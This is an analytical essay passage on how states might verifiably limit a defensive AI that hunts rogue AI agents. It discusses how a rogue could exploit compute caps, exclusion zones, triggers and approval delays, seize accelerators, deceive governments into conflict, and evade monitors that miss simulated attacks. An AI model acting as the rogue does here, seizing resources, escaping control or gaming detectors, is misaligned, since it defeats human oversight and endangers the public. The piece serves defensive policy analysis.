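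A has to identify a rogue AI before it can hunt it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran on this problem, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, about a third of them current or former officials and the rest analysts, played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the opening round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

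The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it.

Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The players also wanted faster attribution, a back channel to China set up in advance, rules of engagement for fighting an AI, and a way to counterattack. They were unsure what a counterattack would look like, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

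These exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. The organisers also wrote uncertainty about the attacker into the opening round, so it isn't surprising that the players worried about it. The more useful finding is that the responses were incompatible, because that means a wrong guess would be damaging.

If a rogue AI attacked state A from servers in state B, A might blame B. If A's defender AI were allowed to strike back abroad, the rogue AI could start a fight between the two states best placed to stop it. In this case, a ban on foreign action would help A by giving its government time to find out who was responsible.

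Governments have begun some of the planning that the players wanted. In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

### Do restrained defenders lose?

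People worried that restraining a defender AI could be fatal before anyone proposed verifying the restraint. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs with abilities about as broad as a person's) would often fail to stop out-of-control ones. Attacking may be easier than defending, and the defenders may lack resources. People may also not trust well-behaved AGIs enough to let them act freely, and responsible owners would hesitate to use them aggressively.

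Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remaining options he discusses are extreme, and he thinks none of them is likely to happen: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct or switch off, or building a huge defensive system after a disaster. A friendly AGI that nobody can switch off is close to the opposite of what B wants from A. A verified limit would also legally require the hesitation that worries Byrnes.

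Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, reach a similar conclusion from legal limits. A defensive AI that follows its owner's wishes has to obey the law, because the owner is liable for what it does, while a rogue AI can hack servers, steal money and use the money to hire people. How much the law restricts the defender depends on its legal form. An AI security company could protect its clients' systems but do little outside them. An AI police force could act only on its own state's territory, and only after someone had broken a law. An AI army or secret service could go further, but its actions abroad might count as acts of war.

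A's defender most resembles the police force. Otto and SammyDMartin add that a rogue AI might gain power without committing a crime, for example by manipulating people, in which case the police would never have grounds to act.

They also propose a "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one domain, and that domain is enough for a takeover, the defence fails even if it succeeds everywhere else. This is true almost by definition, and the hard part is knowing whether any single domain is enough. The theorem is still a useful warning for whoever writes a defender's permissions, since a system that protects every computer in A would be no help if the rogue could order a dangerous virus from a laboratory that the defender may not monitor.

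The law also helps defenders. A lawful AI may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. A bank that finds an intruder can open its logs to A's defender, while the rogue has to break in. Otto and SammyDMartin rate cyberspace as moderately favourable to attackers at present, call their ratings speculative, and conclude that the overall balance between attack and defence is uncertain. That seems fairer than Byrnes's pessimism, since neither study measures the balance. A restrained defender has a handicap, but nobody knows whether it is large enough to decide the outcome.

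A related forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, applies the worry to human opponents, suggesting that vicious people might order their AGI to attack first while better people hoped for peace. B's generals could use this argument as easily as A's. If both did, each side would have a reason to refuse limits and strike early, which verifiable limits are meant to prevent.

### How each limit could help a rogue

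A rogue AI could outgrow a defender whose compute is capped. Suppose a rogue starts with 100 stolen accelerators and doubles its holding every week. It would pass A's cap of 10,000 in less than seven weeks. If A needed 30 days of talks with B to raise the cap, it would have to start them when the rogue had only about 500 accelerators to finish in time. B might think that far too small a threat to justify a bigger defender.

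The rogue might not need to catch up. If producing a suspicious file took a hundredth of the computing that the defender spent examining it, 100 accelerators could keep all 10,000 of the defender's busy. A could reduce the damage by screening files with filters that need little computing before using the more demanding model, but the rogue would look for files that got past the filters.

An area that the defender may not enter gives the rogue a refuge. The rogue can keep copies of itself there, study the defences of A's networks and return after every defeat. The United States had a similar worry about third countries' missiles when it left the ABM Treaty. A refuge is worse for A if the opponent can copy itself, because deleting nearly all its copies may achieve very little.

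A rogue AI can exploit a trigger if it knows what sets it off. If A's defender may leave its home networks only after an attack has damaged 1,000 machines, the rogue can stop at 900 and start another operation later. It can also set off the trigger on purpose, using the same kinds of deception that A might use to unlock its own defender. A might do this to get an excuse to attack B, while the rogue would benefit from any war that kept both states busy.

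A rogue AI that spreads quickly benefits if the defender must wait long for permission to expand its response. Suppose a rogue controls 100 machines and doubles that number every six hours. If approval takes two days, the rogue will control 25,600 machines by the time the defender may expand its response. The same delay would hardly matter if the rogue needed a month to double. So A and B can't judge an approval time without some idea of how fast an attack could grow.

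But limits also protect A from its own defender. Vermeer warns that a hunter could itself escape control or have weaknesses that a rogue exploits. A rogue that captured an unrestricted hunter would gain a tool for breaking into computers worldwide, along with the data centres that ran it. It would gain much less from capturing a defender that hardware confined to A's networks. A limit enforced only in software might not help, because a rogue that took over the model might also be able to change the model's permissions.

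### What it costs to publish a limit

Whatever A reveals to B about a limit, a rogue may find out too. Game theorists have studied a similar problem in security games, where a defender with too few guards chooses at random which targets to protect. The attacker can learn the odds by watching, but not where the guards will be on a given day. Los Angeles airport used a system based on these games to plan checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used one to assign marshals to flights, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014).

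Suppose A has two networks, worth 10 and 6, and its defender can guard only one at a time. A guarded network is always safe and an unguarded one always falls. The rogue attacks one of them, gains exactly what A loses, and knows the odds but not the current choice. Let p be the chance that the defender is guarding the network worth 10. A's expected loss is

10 × (1 − p) if the rogue attacks the network worth 10

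6 × p if the rogue attacks the network worth 6

The rogue will pick whichever is larger, so A does best by making them equal. That happens when p is 0.625, meaning the defender guards the more valuable network 62.5 percent of the time. A's expected loss is then 3.75 whichever network the rogue attacks. A could publish these odds without making its position any worse. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender's best strategy is the same whether or not the attacker can see it.

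Now suppose A has promised that the defender will never enter the network worth 6, perhaps because B's companies also use it. The defender then guards the other network all the time, so the rogue attacks the network worth 6 and A loses 6.

Keeping the exclusion secret would help for a while. In the original game, the rogue's safest plan is to attack the network worth 6 with probability 0.625. If it followed this plan because it didn't know about the exclusion, A's average loss would again be 0.625 × 6 = 3.75. But the rogue would soon notice that its attacks on that network never failed. If the defender were guarding it 37.5 percent of the time, ten attacks in a row would all succeed only about once in 110 tries. If the exclusion is published, the rogue learns at once what it would otherwise have learned from a few attacks, so the lasting damage comes from the exclusion itself.

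A cap on quantity also harms A, since a defender large enough to guard both networks would lose nothing. But announcing the cap doesn't add to the loss, because the defender can still turn up at either network. The difference between a cap on quantity and a ban on entering a particular network grows with the number of networks. Suppose A has 20 networks worth 10 each. A's expected loss is 2.5 if the defender can guard 15 of them at a time and 5 if it can guard 10. If the defender may not enter one of the 20, the loss is 10, however many of the others it can guard.

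This result depends on keeping the current choice hidden. If the rogue can see which of the two networks has a guard, it attacks the other, and the best A can do is guard the more valuable one and lose 6. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for sensors that detect intruders. In its model, an attacker that sees the actual layout can quickly calculate its best route, but the calculation is much harder if the attacker knows only the odds. Even then, the researchers' shortcuts found the best attack in most of the small cases they could check.

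A should therefore avoid giving B a live feed of where its defender is working. Reports that arrive after the defender has moved on would still let B check that the rules were followed. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies games like this, in which the attacker can observe only some of the defender's choices. A could also gain by hiding some of its resources. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues) evaluates this strategy against public commitment. But a verified compute cap would rule out a secret reserve of chips.

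The weakest assumption is that the rogue attacks one network at a time. An AI that can copy itself might attack both at once. With only one guard, A would then do best to protect the network worth 10 and lose 6 every time. That is the same loss as under the exclusion, so randomness would no longer help, and the loss would come from the cap. Korzhyk and colleagues likewise find that many of their results don't hold when attackers can hit several targets at once. Exclusions are therefore the more dangerous limit against a rogue that has to choose its targets, while a low cap may be worse against one that can attack everywhere.

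The other assumptions matter less for the comparison. A real guard sometimes fails, which would raise A's losses under either limit. A may also misjudge what its networks are worth to the rogue, which would make its odds somewhat wrong. Switching the defender between networks takes time, so a patient rogue might detect the change and attack the network the defender had just left.

### Making the limits less useful to a rogue

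One remedy is to show B less. With cryptographic commitments and a sealed room, B could confirm that A had kept to its rules without learning which networks the defender was guarding or how much spare capacity it had. This matters even if A trusts B completely, because a rogue inside B's ministries could learn whatever B's inspectors know. Such proofs would hide the random choices that make a cap tolerable, but they can't hide an excluded area, because the rogue can test for one by attacking.

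Another remedy is to have several defenders, each covering a different area. State A's defender could cover A, state B's could cover B, and other states could run their own or share one. No defender would need to cross a border, and the rogue AI would have fewer refuges. States without a defender would still be a problem, as would any state reluctant to inspect its own servers closely.

Dividing the world into separate areas has a further weakness if a single surviving copy can start again. Suppose a rogue has copies in 20 countries, and each country's defender has a 90 percent chance of clearing its own territory. The chance that all 20 succeed is

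0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

If two defenders cover every country, each with an independent 90 percent chance, the figure rises to 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. But this overlap requires each country to let in someone else's defender. The defenders would also have to differ, because one trick might defeat them all if they used the same model. A jointly run second defender might be easier to accept than a rival's, although the states would have to agree on who controlled it.

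A and B could also base the cap on how much computing power a rogue could plausibly seize. Suppose they estimated that a rogue could seize 5,000 accelerators before anyone noticed. A cap of 10,000 would give the defender twice as many, all in one data centre, while the rogue's would be scattered and at constant risk of discovery. This would preserve Vermeer's compute advantage without giving A an unlimited force. However, the estimate would be very uncertain, and A would have reason to exaggerate it. Better algorithms could also let the rogue do more with the same chips.

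Some of the checks meant for A would also hinder a rogue AI. A central register of chips, with regular location checks, could reveal that accelerators had gone missing. Audits of cloud customers might reveal a rogue renting computing power under a false name. The less computing power a rogue can seize, the lower the cap A can accept, so A should welcome strict checks on chips in third countries.

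### Limits that lift in an emergency

As a compromise, A's limits could apply in normal times and lift when a rogue attacks, but someone would then have to decide quickly whether the emergency is real. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Axios reports that, by Anthropic's figures, monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in every trial. A rogue that could practise against such a monitor would use the attacks the monitor never caught, so A's limits would stay in place.

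A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms. In their simulations, Lin and colleagues give their weakest sensor a 30 percent chance of detecting an intruder and a 0.15 percent chance of a false alarm. The strongest has a 76 percent chance of detection and a 0.55 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent with 100 of the weak sensors and about 42 percent with 100 of the strong ones. The researchers chose the sensors' rates rather than measuring them, but any real detector faces the same trade-off. They also cap the total false-alarm rate, which limits how many sensors the defender can use.

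False alarms matter more when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a real one comes every five years, and A's detector catches 90 percent of them but gives a false alarm on one ordinary day in 1,000. A would lift its limits about 0.18 times a year in real emergencies and 0.37 times a year by mistake. Two in three of those decisions would be mistakes, and B could not easily tell a mistake from a deliberate excuse.

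A second detector, run by a third state, would make false alarms much rarer. If it had the same error rates as the first and the two failed independently, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. But they would agree on only 81 percent of real emergencies, so the limits would stay in place in nearly one in five. Their failures would also not be independent if a rogue AI was trying to deceive both.

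The agreement also has to settle what happens if nobody answers in time. A and B could borrow OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alarm about its own agents, and lift A's limits if B hadn't objected by then. In the earlier example, where the rogue doubles its machines every six hours, it would grow by only about 6 percent during that delay. But acting by default is much safer for OpenAI, whose staff only pause an AI when the deadline passes. That wastes some work if the alarm was false, whereas releasing a defender into B's networks by mistake could start a war.

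The answer could differ between limits. Extra computing at home is relatively safe for B, so A might be allowed to add it first and explain later. For example, A could keep 20,000 more accelerators on ordinary commercial work under B's monitoring, and switch them to the defender when A declared an emergency. B would see the switch at once. B might still worry that A would use the extra capacity against it, but the limits on where the defender could act would remain in force.

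Permission for a defender to act abroad should come from the state that owns the territory. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that a defender may lawfully stop an AI if that AI's owner approves, and states could apply the same idea to their networks. If a rogue was using servers in a third country, that country's government could sign a permit for A's defender to act on a list of machines for, say, 72 hours. B could do the same for its own servers. A could not then let its defender act abroad just by declaring an emergency, and a rogue trying to send A's defender into B would have to deceive both governments.

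Permits would be slow unless the governments had agreed on the procedure in advance and had a secure way to communicate, which the RAND players also wanted. A government might refuse, or a rogue might have compromised the officials who hold the keys. A would then have to choose between leaving the rogue in its refuge and breaking its promise to B.
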